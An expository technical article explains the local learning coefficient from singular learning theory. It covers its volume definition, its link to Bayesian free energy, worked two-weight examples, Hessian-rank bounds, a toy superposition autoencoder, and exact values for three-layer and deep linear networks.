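# The local learning coefficient as a measure of how many weight directions training constrains

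## What the local learning coefficient measures

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures the complexity of a trained neural network. A network computes its output from numerical weights, which training adjusts to lower the loss, the network's average error. Many combined changes to a trained network's weights barely affect its loss. The LLC measures how fast the volume of weight settings with nearly as low a loss shrinks as the tolerated increase in loss shrinks. Researchers interpret twice the LLC as an effective parameter count. The measure comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed from the late 1990s using algebraic geometry.

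A network with d weights is one point in a d-dimensional space of weight settings. A weight direction is a direction in that space, which represents a combined change to the weights. The training loss is the average error over the training sample, and the population loss is the average error over the distribution the sample came from. Error here means negative log likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Mean squared error and cross-entropy, the two most common training objectives, both have this form. A minimum is a point from which no small step lowers the loss.

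Near a minimum, the loss can rise steeply in some weight directions, slowly in others, and not at all in the rest. Suppose a model has two weights and its output depends only on their sum. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, so the data constrain only one direction.

### Why the parameter count fails

In classical statistics, the number of constrained directions is d, the number of parameters, which is correct for regular models. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as regular if different weight settings always give different probability distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how sharply the model's predictions respond to small changes in the weights. It is positive definite when moving the weights in any direction changes the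 predictions to first order. A model that is not regular is called singular.

Neural networks are singular. For example, if a hidden unit has an outgoing weight of zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), which did much to bring the theory to machine learning, finds that in many-layered networks generally, the Fisher matrix is degenerate, as is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) at the best weights. The best weights then tend to form continuous families instead of isolated points, as *Dead Directions* (2026) describes. Mixture models and hidden Markov models are singular too, and Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, argues that any model built to extract hidden structure naturally becomes singular.

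The parameter count is also the same at every minimum of a given network, so it cannot distinguish a solution that uses all the hidden units from one that uses only half of them.

### The definition by volume

Take a minimum w₀ of the population loss L, and a small ball around it in which no point has a lower loss. For a tolerance ε > 0, let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w₀) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero, V(ε) behaves as

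V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c > 0. The exponent λ is the LLC at w₀. It is always a positive rational number. The whole number m is the multiplicity, and when m is 1 the logarithm drops out and leaves a plain power law.

Near the minimum of a regular model, the loss is a quadratic bowl. In suitable coordinates, the excess loss is a₁w₁² + … + a_d·w_d², with every coefficient positive. The weight settings with excess loss at most ε fill an ellipsoid whose half-width along axis i is √(ε/aᵢ). Each of the d axes contributes a factor of ε^(1/2), so the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2, half the parameter count. The steepness of the bowl affects the constant c but not the exponent.

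Now suppose a single weight w has excess loss w⁴ instead of w². The values with excess loss of at most ε form an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4, compared with 1/2 for the quadratic. At ε = 0.0001, the interval has length 0.02 for the quadratic and 0.2 for the quartic. At ε = 0.00000001, the lengths are 0.0002 and 0.02. The quartic still has a single best value, so the weight is constrained, but its interval shrinks more slowly as ε decreases. Researchers in singular learning theory use "degeneracy" for both this case and weights that are completely free.

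A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, so 2λ can be read as an effective parameter count. Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, already noted that 2λ equals the number of parameters in regular models and is smaller than that number in neural networks. On this scale the quartic weight counts as half a parameter. An effective parameter count of 40 can therefore come from 40 fully constrained directions or from a larger number of weakly constrained ones.

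Researchers use terms like "effective dimension" loosely. The tutorial *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* calls λ itself the "effective dimension", but doubles λ in its worked example. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) also describes an effective parameter count, but bases it on a modified loss and a finite amount of data. Readers comparing figures across papers should first check for a factor of two.

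The definition can also be interpreted in bits. Specifying a region that fills a fraction p of the ball takes −log₂ p bits, so a smaller V(ε) means a longer description. Halving an already small ε reduces V(ε) by a factor of about 2^λ, which adds about λ bits to the description. In a regular model with 100 weights, that is 50 bits, or half a bit per weight, because the loss is quadratic and halving ε narrows the range of each weight by a factor of √2. The idea of measuring a network by the bits needed to specify its minimum goes back at least to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. Lau and colleagues keep the idea and correct the volume law for degenerate minima.

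### Free energy and the Bayesian information criterion

The exponent matters to statisticians because it also sets the price of complexity in Bayesian inference. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a distribution φ(w) over weight settings, and reweights it by how well each setting explains n training examples. The free energy of a region of weight space is the negative logarithm of the total weight that the region receives:

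Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

where Lₙ is the training loss. Lower free energy means a more probable region. For large n, and for a neighbourhood of w₀,

Fₙ ≈ n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n

up to terms that stay bounded as n grows. A rough argument shows why the volume exponent turns up. A setting whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n gets an exponentially small weight, so the integral is roughly exp(−n·Lₙ(w₀)) times V(1/n). By the volume law V(1/n) is proportional to n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1), and minus its logarithm supplies the other two terms. The rigorous proof has to control the random difference between training loss and population loss, and most of the theory's assumptions serve that purpose.

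The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard tool for choosing between statistical models, scores a model by n·Lₙ(ŵ) + (d/2)·log n, where ŵ is the best-fitting setting. This is Watanabe's formula with d/2 in place of λ. The textbook derivation of the BIC replaces the loss near ŵ with a quadratic and evaluates a Gaussian integral, whose value is (2π/n)^(d/2) divided by the square root of the determinant of the Hessian. In a singular model that determinant can be zero, in which case the derivation fails, but Watanabe's formula still holds.

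The formula describes a trade-off between fit and complexity. Suppose one region of weight space has a loss lower by 0.001 per example than another, but an LLC higher by 5. Its better fit lowers its free energy by 0.001·n relative to the other region, and its complexity raises it by 5·log n. If one ignores the smaller terms, the simpler region has the lower free energy up to about 54,500 examples, and the more accurate region has the lower free energy beyond that. The coefficient also appears in the expected loss of Bayesian prediction on new data, which Watanabe's review *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) gives as the best achievable loss plus λ/n, to leading order. The name "learning coefficient" comes from this result.

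This theory applies to Bayesian inference, which averages over weight settings, but engineers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path through them. Lau and colleagues suspect that gradient descent also favours low-LLC solutions, but say that only the Bayesian case is rigorously justified. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) lists as a central open question whether the theory predicts what gradient descent selects.

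### Global coefficient, threshold and local coefficient

Three names are used for closely related numbers. The learning coefficient, without "local", is the volume exponent over the whole weight space, with volume measured by the prior. Lau and colleagues credit it to Watanabe's *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines* (2001), though the λ·log n law already appears in his papers from the late 1990s. His 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, is the standard reference.

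The local learning coefficient equals the real log canonical threshold (RLCT) from algebraic geometry as long as the prior is positive on the optimal weights. Otherwise the two can differ. For example, Jeffreys' prior, a common default in statistics, vanishes at singularities and gives a learning coefficient of at least d/2. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) takes the local learning coefficient to be half of an RLCT, because it uses the RLCT of a set of functions that all vanish at the optimal weights. The loss behaves like the sum of their squares, and squaring halves the threshold.

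Geometers compute the threshold by a change of variables. By a 1964 theorem of Hironaka, the space can be covered by pieces, each with new coordinates u in which the excess loss is a product of even powers u₁^(2k₁)·…·u_d^(2k_d) and the volume element is multiplied by |u₁^(h₁)·…·u_d^(h_d)|. The threshold is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) over all coordinates and all pieces. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates that tie for this minimum within one piece.

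In *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, Watanabe computes the coefficient for a network with two hidden units, a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx), when the true function is zero. After the change of variables, one coordinate enters the loss with power 6 and the volume element with power 3. This gives (3 + 1)/6 = 2/3, the smallest value any coordinate gives. The effective parameter count is therefore 4/3, compared with the network's four weights.

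That value is for the origin, where all four weights are zero. The network also computes the zero function when a and c are zero and b and d are, say, 1 and 2. Near that point the excess loss is a quadratic bowl in a and c, and b and d are free, so the exponent is 1 and the count is 2. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) defines the global coefficient as the smallest of the local ones, which here is 2/3.

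A local version is the useful one because a trained network sits at one particular point. Watanabe's book sketches the idea. Lau and colleagues turned it into the volume definition above, which applies to any local minimum, not only the best one, and devised an estimator that runs on large networks. They posted the paper in 2023 and published it in 2025 at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. For the free energy formula to hold in the ball, they also require w₀ to be at least as degenerate as any equally good point nearby, because a more degenerate neighbour would dominate the integral.

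The local learning coefficient can rarely be calculated exactly. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that suitable coordinates exist, but *Dead Directions* points out that nobody can compute them in practice for a typical network.

### Changes of coordinates

Two networks that compute the same function with differently scaled weights should have the same complexity, but many older measures of flatness can give them different values. Such pairs are easy to construct in networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so multiplying the weight into it by a positive number and dividing the weight out of it by the same number leaves the network's output the same.

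Suppose a unit has incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, both positive, and receives positive inputs whose mean square is 1. If the target is the input plus noise of variance 1, the excess loss is ½(ab − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1. On that curve, the trace of the Hessian, a common measure of sharpness, is a² + b². It is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), although the function is the same at both points. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used such rescaling symmetries to build equivalent networks at arbitrarily sharper minima, and concluded that most notions of flatness cannot directly explain why networks do well on new data. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) adds that rescaling also changes the gradient, so the same objection would apply equally to training by gradient descent.

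The LLC is 1/2 at both points. Lau and colleagues give a short proof that a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse leaves the LLC unchanged. Such a change stretches volume by a factor that varies from place to place, but near w₀ the factor stays between two positive constants c₁ and c₂. The new volume therefore lies between c₁V(ε) and c₂V(ε). Multiplying a power law by a constant doesn't change its exponent, and the multiplicity is unchanged for the same reason.

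The invariance is exact only in the limit as the tolerance goes to zero. In the example, the strip of settings within a fixed small tolerance is about seven times narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), though both strips shrink at the same rate. Any practical estimator uses a finite tolerance, so it can only approximate the invariance. At a minimum, a smooth change of coordinates preserves the rank of the Hessian, which is the number of directions in which the loss curves quadratically, but in general this rank only bounds the LLC.

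### What the theory assumes

The first assumption, which Hironaka's theorem relies on, is that the log likelihood ratio between the best model and any other is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series in the weights represents it near every point. Networks with tanh units can meet this condition, but the ReLU, which is widely used, has a kink at zero and is not analytic there. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Watanabe shows in his review that the theory still holds if the excess loss is an analytic function times a positive one, and Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, studies learning coefficients for three-layer ReLU networks.

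Essential uniqueness requires all optimal weight settings to give the same distribution, even if the weights differ. A model that can only predict +1 or −1 when the true mean is 0 violates this condition, because the two predictions are equally good but different. The local theory requires agreement only inside the ball.

Let r be the log likelihood ratio between the best model and a nearby one on a single example. Relatively finite variance means that the average of r, which is the excess loss, is at least some fixed positive multiple of the average of r². A nearby model with almost the same average loss as the best one therefore can't differ much from it on individual examples. The condition holds if the model is regular for the data or if some weight setting reproduces the true distribution exactly.

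Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, constructs a case where the usual link between the volume exponent and learning fails. The data are points in the plane, scattered around the origin. The model has one parameter a and places its centre at (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)), so the squared distance from the model's centre to the true one is a⁴ + 1. Near a = 0, the model's centre moves almost along a circle around the true centre, so the average loss rises only as a⁴/2 while the predictions change in proportion to a. Sampling noise can then push the best-fitting centre a long way along the circle. The volume exponent is still 1/4, but the Bayesian prediction error approaches its limit at the rate n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n.

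When a second network generates the training labels, the last two conditions hold by construction, provided the network under study can represent that second network. With real images or text, probably no weight setting matches the true distribution, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the variance condition is there. If the variance condition fails, the LLC of an analytic model still describes how volume scales around a minimum, but the free energy formula no longer follows from the LLC.

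## Small models whose coefficient can be worked out exactly

For some models with two weights, a short integral gives the exact LLC.

### Five surfaces with two weights

Each model has two weights, x and y, and its excess loss is one of x² + y², x², x² + y⁴, x²y² or x²y⁴. Each of these functions is zero at the origin and never negative, so the origin is a minimum. Both weights range from −1 to 1, and V(ε) is the area of the part of this square where the excess loss is below ε. Using a square instead of a ball doesn't affect the exponent.

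The region where x² + y² is less than ε is a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ is 1, as expected for a regular model with two parameters. For x², the region is a strip of width 2√ε and length 2. Its area is 4√ε, so λ is 1/2, and y adds nothing to it because y is free.

For the loss x² + y⁴, substituting x = ε^(1/2)·s and y = ε^(1/4)·t turns the condition x² + y⁴ < ε into s² + t⁴ < 1, which doesn't involve ε. The region s² + t⁴ < 1 has an area of about 3.5, and converting back to x and y multiplies that area by ε^(1/2)·ε^(1/4). The original region therefore has an area of about 3.5·ε^(3/4), so λ is 3/4. The exponents add when the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights. Here x² contributes 1/2 and y⁴ contributes 1/4.

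The products need an actual integral. The loss x²y² is below ε when |xy| < δ, where δ = √ε. By symmetry, it is enough to measure the quarter of the square where both weights are positive and multiply by four. For x between 0 and δ, every y up to 1 qualifies, which gives an area of δ. For x between δ and 1, y can go up to δ/x, and the integral of δ/x from δ to 1 is δ·log(1/δ). The total is

V(ε) = 4δ + 4δ·log(1/δ) = 4√ε + 2√ε·log(1/ε).

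The power is 1/2, and the extra logarithm matches the volume law with multiplicity m = 2. The logarithm appears because every tenfold range of x between δ and 1 contributes the same area, and the number of these ranges grows as ε falls.

For x²y⁴ the condition is |x|y² < δ. In the positive quarter, every x qualifies while y is below √δ, which gives an area of √δ. For larger y, x can go up to δ/y², and integrating from √δ to 1 gives √δ − δ. Four times the sum is

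V(ε) = 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2).

The first term dominates for small ε, so λ is 1/4. Lau and colleagues illustrate their definition with x²y⁴ and x² + y². At ε = 10⁻⁸, the low-loss area is about 0.08 for x²y⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁸ for x² + y², a ratio of roughly 2.5 million.

The exponent λ depends on how fast the loss rises as well as on whether it rises, so counting the directions in which it rises would not give these values. From the origin, x² + y⁴ and x² + y² both rise in every direction, but λ is 3/4 for the first and 1 for the second. Similarly, x²y² and x²y⁴ are both flat along the two axes and rise in every other direction, but λ is twice as large for x²y².

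Partly constrained directions also occur in ordinary statistics. Suppose a statistician fits a mixture of two normal distributions, αN(μ₁, 1) + (1 − α)N(μ₂, 1), to data drawn from a single standard normal distribution. The model has three parameters, so λ would be 3/2 if the model were regular. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (Takio and Suzuki, 2025) gives the learning coefficient as 3/4.

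This value arises because the excess loss has the same form as x² + y⁴. When α = 1/2 and both means are close to zero, the mixture has mean M = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2, and its variance exceeds 1 by D²/4, where D = μ₁ − μ₂ is the gap between the means. To leading order, the excess loss is M²/2 + D⁴/64. The data therefore fully constrain the overall mean, constrain the gap half as much, and leave α free.

Takio and Suzuki also give a formula for mixtures of Poisson distributions, which describe counts. If the true mixture has K components and the model has H, the coefficient λ is (3K + H − 2)/4. When H equals K, this is (2H − 1)/2, half the number of parameters, since the model has H rates and H − 1 independent proportions. Each extra component adds two parameters but raises λ by only 1/4, so it counts as half a parameter when 2λ is used as the parameter count.

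### What resolution of singularities does

The previous section's formula, in which λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k), follows from a one-line integral. Suppose the excess loss is u^(2k) and the volume element is |u|^h du. The loss is below ε when |u| < ε^(1/(2k)), and integrating |u|^h over that range gives a constant times ε^((h+1)/(2k)). With several coordinates, the smallest exponent dominates as ε goes to zero, and coordinates that tie for it contribute logarithmic factors.

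The surface x²y⁴ is already a product of even powers, and its volume element is dx dy, so every h is 0. The exponents are 1/2 for x and 1/4 for y, and λ is the smaller one, 1/4. For x²y², both exponents are 1/2, so λ = 1/2, and m = 2 because the two are tied.

A sum such as x² + y² first needs new coordinates, x = u and y = uv, where v is the slope of the line from the origin to the point (x, y). The loss becomes u²(1 + v²), and the area element becomes |u| du dv. The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so it doesn't affect the coefficient. Then k = 1 and h = 1, so the coefficient is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Near the y-axis v becomes very large, so a second set of coordinates, with x and y swapped, covers that region and gives the same value.

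Geometers call this substitution blowing up the origin. It replaces the origin with a line of slopes and leaves the rest of the plane unchanged. Curves that cross at the origin with different slopes no longer meet there, and the loss near each of the new points is often simpler. Resolution of singularities repeats such steps until the loss near every point is a product of powers of the coordinates, times a factor that is never zero.

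The loss x² + y⁴ needs two blow-ups. The first, y = u and x = uv, gives u²(v² + u²), whose second factor still vanishes at u = v = 0. The second, v = uw, turns the loss into u⁴(w² + 1). Each blow-up contributes a factor of |u| to the area element, which becomes u² du dw. The exponent is (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4, and no other piece gives a smaller value.

A third way to compute the same numbers uses a zeta function, which Takio and Suzuki define as the integral of K(θ)^z over the prior, where K is the excess loss and z is a complex number. The learning coefficient λ is the distance from zero to the nearest point on the negative axis where this function becomes infinite. For x²y⁴ with a uniform prior on the positive quarter of the square, the integral is 1/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)). It becomes infinite at z = −1/2 and z = −1/4, so λ is 1/4. For x²y², the integral is 1/(2z + 1)², whose squared denominator corresponds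 to the multiplicity of 2.

### Bounds from the rank of the Hessian

Resolution is impractical for large models, but numerical software can estimate the rank of a Hessian. If the Hessian at a minimum has rank r in a model with d weights, then

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

At the minimum, the weight coordinates split into a, the r coordinates along which the loss curves quadratically, and b, the remaining d − r.

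The lower bound, λ ≥ r/2, is an established result. With b held fixed, the loss near the minimum is a bowl in a with positive curvature in every direction, and its bottom is never below the minimum loss. The values of a with excess loss below ε therefore lie within a distance proportional to √ε of the bottom, so their volume is at most a constant times ε^(r/2). This holds for every b, so V(ε) is also at most a constant times ε^(r/2), and λ can't be less than r/2.

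The upper bound on λ comes from a box that lies entirely inside the low-loss region. The box extends to c·ε^(1/2) in a and c·ε^(1/4) in b, where c is a small constant. In the Taylor expansion of the excess loss, terms of the form a², ab² and b⁴ are then at most proportional to ε, and the other mixed and higher terms are smaller. A b³ term would be too large, of size ε^(3/4), but it can't occur at a minimum because it changes sign with b and would take the loss below its minimum on one side. If c is small enough, the whole box therefore has excess loss below ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(r/2 + (d−r)/4), so λ is at most r/2 + (d−r)/4.

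The upper bound comes from a post on LessWrong, an online forum. The author had not found it in the literature and proves it by rescaling the free energy integral, which amounts to the same argument. The five surfaces are consistent with both bounds:

| Excess loss | Hessian rank r | Lower bound | λ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x² | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| x² + y⁴ | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
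| x²y² | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x²y⁴ | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The bounds are tight only when most directions are quadratic. For a network with a million weights and a Hessian of rank 10,000, they place λ between 5,000 and 252,500. If the fourth-order terms in b also vanish, the same argument works with a longer box and replaces (d − r)/4 with (d − r)/6, but checking those terms in a large network takes a lot of computation. Determining the rank also requires choosing a cut-off, because computed eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero.

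The lower bound is exact at minimally singular minima, where suitable coordinates turn the excess loss into a sum of squares of some of the coordinates and the others have no effect. The surface x² is an example. At such a minimum λ is r/2, so counting constrained directions gives the right answer.

### A toy autoencoder with six features

Minimally singular points also occur in non-linear networks. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) found exact coefficients for several solutions of a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The design comes from Elhage and colleagues' 2022 work on superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions.

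This version has six inputs, one for each feature, which it compresses to two hidden values and then expands to six outputs. Each feature i has two weights, which form a vector Wᵢ in the plane, and a bias bᵢ, so the model has 18 parameters. Only one feature is active in each data point, with a strength x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If feature j is active, output i is ReLU(x·(Wᵢ·Wⱼ) + bᵢ), where Wᵢ·Wⱼ is a dot product. Ideally, output j would be x and the others zero. Vectors less than a right angle apart interfere, and negative biases suppress some of this interference.

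Chen and colleagues showed that regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero. In the 6-gon, the six arrows point to the corners of a regular hexagon, each with length 1.32 and bias −0.62. In the 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a pentagon, each with length 1.17 and bias −0.28, and the network ignores the sixth feature.

Rotating all the arrows together leaves every dot product unchanged, so every solution with non-zero arrows has at least one free direction. The 6-gon has no other free direction. The loss is quadratic in the remaining 17 directions, so λ is 17/2 = 8.5.

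The 5-gon has three more free directions, which are the three weights of the sixth feature. If the sixth bias is negative and the sixth arrow is short, the sixth output is exactly zero whichever feature is active. The sixth feature also has no effect on the other outputs, because their negative biases outweigh its small contribution. Small changes to the sixth arrow and bias therefore do not change the loss at all. This leaves 14 constrained directions, so λ = 7. The same network with only five features has 15 weights, and its 5-gon also has λ = 7, so the sixth feature's unused weights add nothing to λ.

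The 5-gon variant that Chen and colleagues write as 5⁺ has a positive sixth bias. The network still can't recover the sixth feature's strength, but it can output a constant. The best constant is the feature's average value, 1/12, because the feature is active a sixth of the time with an average strength of 1/2. Using it lowers the loss by 1/144, or about 0.007. The sixth arrow must now have length zero and the bias must be exactly 1/12, so all three weights are constrained and λ is again 8.5.

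| Solution | Constrained directions | Exact λ | Estimated λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 14 | 7 | 7.7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | 17 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 17 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.04819 |

Going from the 5-gon to either of the others therefore fixes three more parameters. All three solutions are minimally singular, so each of these parameters adds 1/2 and the coefficient rises by exactly 3/2. If the loss had risen as the fourth power in the three new directions, the increase would have been 3/4.

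The estimates in the table come from the sampling method of Lau and colleagues. They are 0.5 to 1.4 too high, and their standard deviations across sampling runs are 0.6 to 1.3. The 5-gon correctly has the lowest estimate, but the estimates for the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon differ even though their exact values are equal.

### The autoencoder under Bayesian sampling and gradient descent

The exact values allow a test of the free energy formula. The 6-gon's loss is lower than the 5-gon's by 0.02055 per example, and its λ is higher by 1.5. Chen and colleagues also included a constant for the prior, a standard normal distribution that makes large weights less probable. It adds about 2.75 to the free energy of the 6-gon relative to the 5-gon. The two free energies are equal when

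0.02055·n = 1.5·log n + 2.75,

which gives n ≈ 601. The constant matters at this size, since without it the crossing would be at about 445.

To check the prediction, they sampled from the Bayesian posterior, the prior reweighted by the data, at a range of data set sizes. At each size they drew 3,000 samples for each of ten data sets and sorted the samples by the number of corners and positive biases. The 6-gon replaced the 5-gon as the most common solution between 600 and 700 examples, close to the predicted value. The typical λ in the posterior therefore rose from 7 to 8.5 as the data grew.

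The paper's likelihood has a factor of 1/2 in front of the squared error, but the loss in the calculation does not. Including the factor would move the predicted crossing to about 1,300, so the prediction agrees with the sampling results only if the sampler also left it out. The comparison also covers a limited range, because below about 400 examples many samples were far from any known solution, and at 4,000 the sampler tended to get stuck near its starting point.

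The same formula explains why the 5⁺-gon never dominates, although its loss is lower than the 5-gon's. The difference is so small that it would take about 1,590 examples to outweigh the 5⁺-gon's extra 3/2 in λ. The 6-gon, which has the same λ as the 5⁺-gon but a much lower loss, overtakes both well before that.

Chen and colleagues also trained the network by gradient descent. In one set of 30 runs, they started it near a 4-gon, which represents only four features, and trained it on 1,000 examples. In a minority of these runs, the network moved from one solution to another during training. The loss stayed level for long stretches and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated λ rose at each drop. One route led from variants of the 4-gon to the 5-gon and then to the 5⁺-gon. A second set of 400 runs, which started from posterior samples at n = 100, also had plateaus at the losses of the known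 solutions, with higher λ estimates at the lower losses.

No training run went from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although this was the clearest change in the Bayesian experiment. Chen and colleagues suggest that a Bayesian transition may have no counterpart in training when the two regions are far apart or separated by a high barrier, or that the transition may occur in training but only rarely. Training could therefore end at the 5⁺-gon with a loss of 0.0618, even though the 6-gon has the same λ and a lower loss of 0.0482.

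Chen and colleagues propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that every transition in training corresponds to a transition in the posterior at some sample size. Their free energy curves support it for all but two of the transitions they observed. The result is inconclusive for those two, which are between highly degenerate 4-gons.

The evidence from early training rests on estimates alone. At a 4-gon, some pairs of arrows are exactly at right angles, and the kink in the ReLU makes the loss non-analytic there. With four features, approaching the 4-gon from different sides gives coefficients of 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5. With six features, nobody has an exact value. The estimates for some of the most degenerate solutions were negative because the sampler moved into a neighbouring region with lower loss. Smaller sampling steps reduced the problem. With step sizes chosen by hand, the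 estimates still generally rose as the loss fell.

### Networks with one hidden layer

Few exact values are known for non-linear networks. Closed forms exist for deep linear networks and for some networks with quadratic activations, and Aoyagi has derived exact values or upper bounds for several families of three-layer networks (an input layer, one hidden layer and an output layer). *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) extends the upper bounds to a much wider range of activation functions.

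A network with N inputs, H hidden units and M outputs learns from data generated by a smaller network of the same kind with H* hidden units, so the other H − H* units are redundant. The bound applies at points where the needed units match the smaller network and the redundant units have all weights equal to zero. All M + N weights of each needed unit count, so these units contribute (M + N)·H* to the effective parameter count 2λ. The redundant units contribute less, and Kurumadani describes their share as a shopping problem.

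The redundant units' contribution to the bound on 2λ is a count of terms in the Taylor expansion of the network's output. Only orders at which the activation function has a nonzero derivative at the origin are included, and with one input and one output there is one term of each such order. Terms are counted from the lowest order up until their orders add up to N(H − H*), the number of weights into the redundant units, or the count reaches M(H − H*), the number of weights out of them. The last term may be counted as a fraction to meet the limit exactly. A term of order m contains the m-th power of the incoming weights, so higher-order terms fade faster as those weights shrink, which is why they use up more of the first limit.

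The two-unit tanh network in the previous section is a simple example. Its true function is zero, so both units are redundant, and with one input and one output the budget and the demand are both 2. Tanh has non-zero derivatives at the origin only for odd orders, so the items use 1, 3, 5 and so on from the budget. The first item uses 1, and the remaining 1 covers a third of the second. That gives 2λ ≤ 4/3, or λ ≤ 2/3, and this bound equals the value Watanabe obtained by resolution.

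With 100 redundant tanh units instead of two, the orders of the derivatives counted in the bound can add up to at most 100. Only tanh's odd-order derivatives are non-zero at zero, and the first ten odd numbers add up to 100, so exactly ten derivatives are counted. The effective parameter count is then at most 10, for a network with 200 weights. The bound also depends on the activation function. Swish, a smooth relative of the ReLU, has non-zero derivatives of orders 1 and 2 at zero, so the second derivative counted has order 2 instead of 3. For two redundant units, this raises the bound on λ from 2/3 to 3/4.

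When the network has a single input, Kurumadani's bound agrees with the exact values known from earlier work. With two or more inputs, the bound can be too high, and it is in some cases with a linear activation. The bound is exact if a certain matrix has full rank for every non-zero choice of the redundant units' incoming weights. Where the rank drops, the part of the weight space that the proof doesn't cover could have a smaller exponent.

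The theorem also assumes that the network can reproduce the true distribution exactly and that its activation function is analytic and zero at the origin, which excludes the ReLU. For polynomial activations, it covers only the case where the true network has no hidden units. Kurumadani notes that broadly applicable formulas for the coefficient remain largely unknown, even for a single hidden layer.

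## Deep linear networks: testing the estimator against known answers

For large networks, researchers estimate the LLC by sampling weights near a minimum. To check these estimates, they need large networks whose LLC is known, and deep linear networks are the main example.

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no activation function in between:

y = W_N · … · W₂ · W₁ · x

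A deep linear network computes the same function as a single matrix, the product of its weight matrices. Extra layers therefore add weights but no new functions. They also change the geometry of the loss, because many sets of matrices have the same product. For example, replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹, for any invertible matrix G, leaves W₂W₁ unchanged. The best solution is a single point when there is one matrix, but the solutions form continuous families when there are two or more.

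### Aoyagi's formula

Aoyagi published an exact formula for the global learning coefficient of these networks in 2024 and restated it in a simpler form in 2025. Suppose the data come from a linear map of rank r, where the rank is the number of independent rows in its matrix. Let H₀ be the number of inputs, H_N the number of outputs and H₁ to H_{N−1} the widths of the hidden layers. The spare width of a layer is Δᵢ = Hᵢ − r. Then

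λ = r(H₀ + H_N − r)/2 + [S²/ℓ − Q + a(ℓ − a)/ℓ]/4.

S is the sum of the spare widths of the ℓ + 1 narrowest layers, counting the input and output as layers, and Q is the sum of the squares of those spare widths. The number ℓ is chosen so that each of these layers has a spare width of at most S/ℓ and every other layer has more. If all widths are equal, the sums include every layer. The whole number a is S − ℓ(⌈S/ℓ⌉ − 1), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

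Specifying a matrix of rank r takes r(H₀ + H_N − r) independent numbers, and the data constrain all of them, which gives the first term. The second term comes from the spare width, which must contribute nothing to the output. This term is zero if any layer has no spare width. Aoyagi also shows that adding biases to every layer raises λ by half the number of outputs, because the output biases can absorb the effect of the other biases.

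*Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) proves that λ for a deep linear network is half the codimension of the set of solutions. The codimension is the number of weights minus the dimension of the largest family of solutions, so 2λ is a whole number of constraints.

### A network with 18 weights

A linear network with three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs has two 3×3 matrices, or 18 weights. If the true map has rank 1, every spare width is 2, so ℓ = 2, S = 6, Q = 12 and a = 2. The first term of the formula is 5/2 and the second is (18 − 12 + 0)/4 = 3/2, so the global coefficient is 4.

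The local coefficient can be higher. When W₂ is invertible, W₁ has rank 1, and near that point the nine entries of W₂W₁ can replace the nine entries of W₁ as coordinates. The loss is then a quadratic bowl in those nine coordinates and doesn't depend on W₂, so λ is 9/2, the same as for a single 3×3 matrix.

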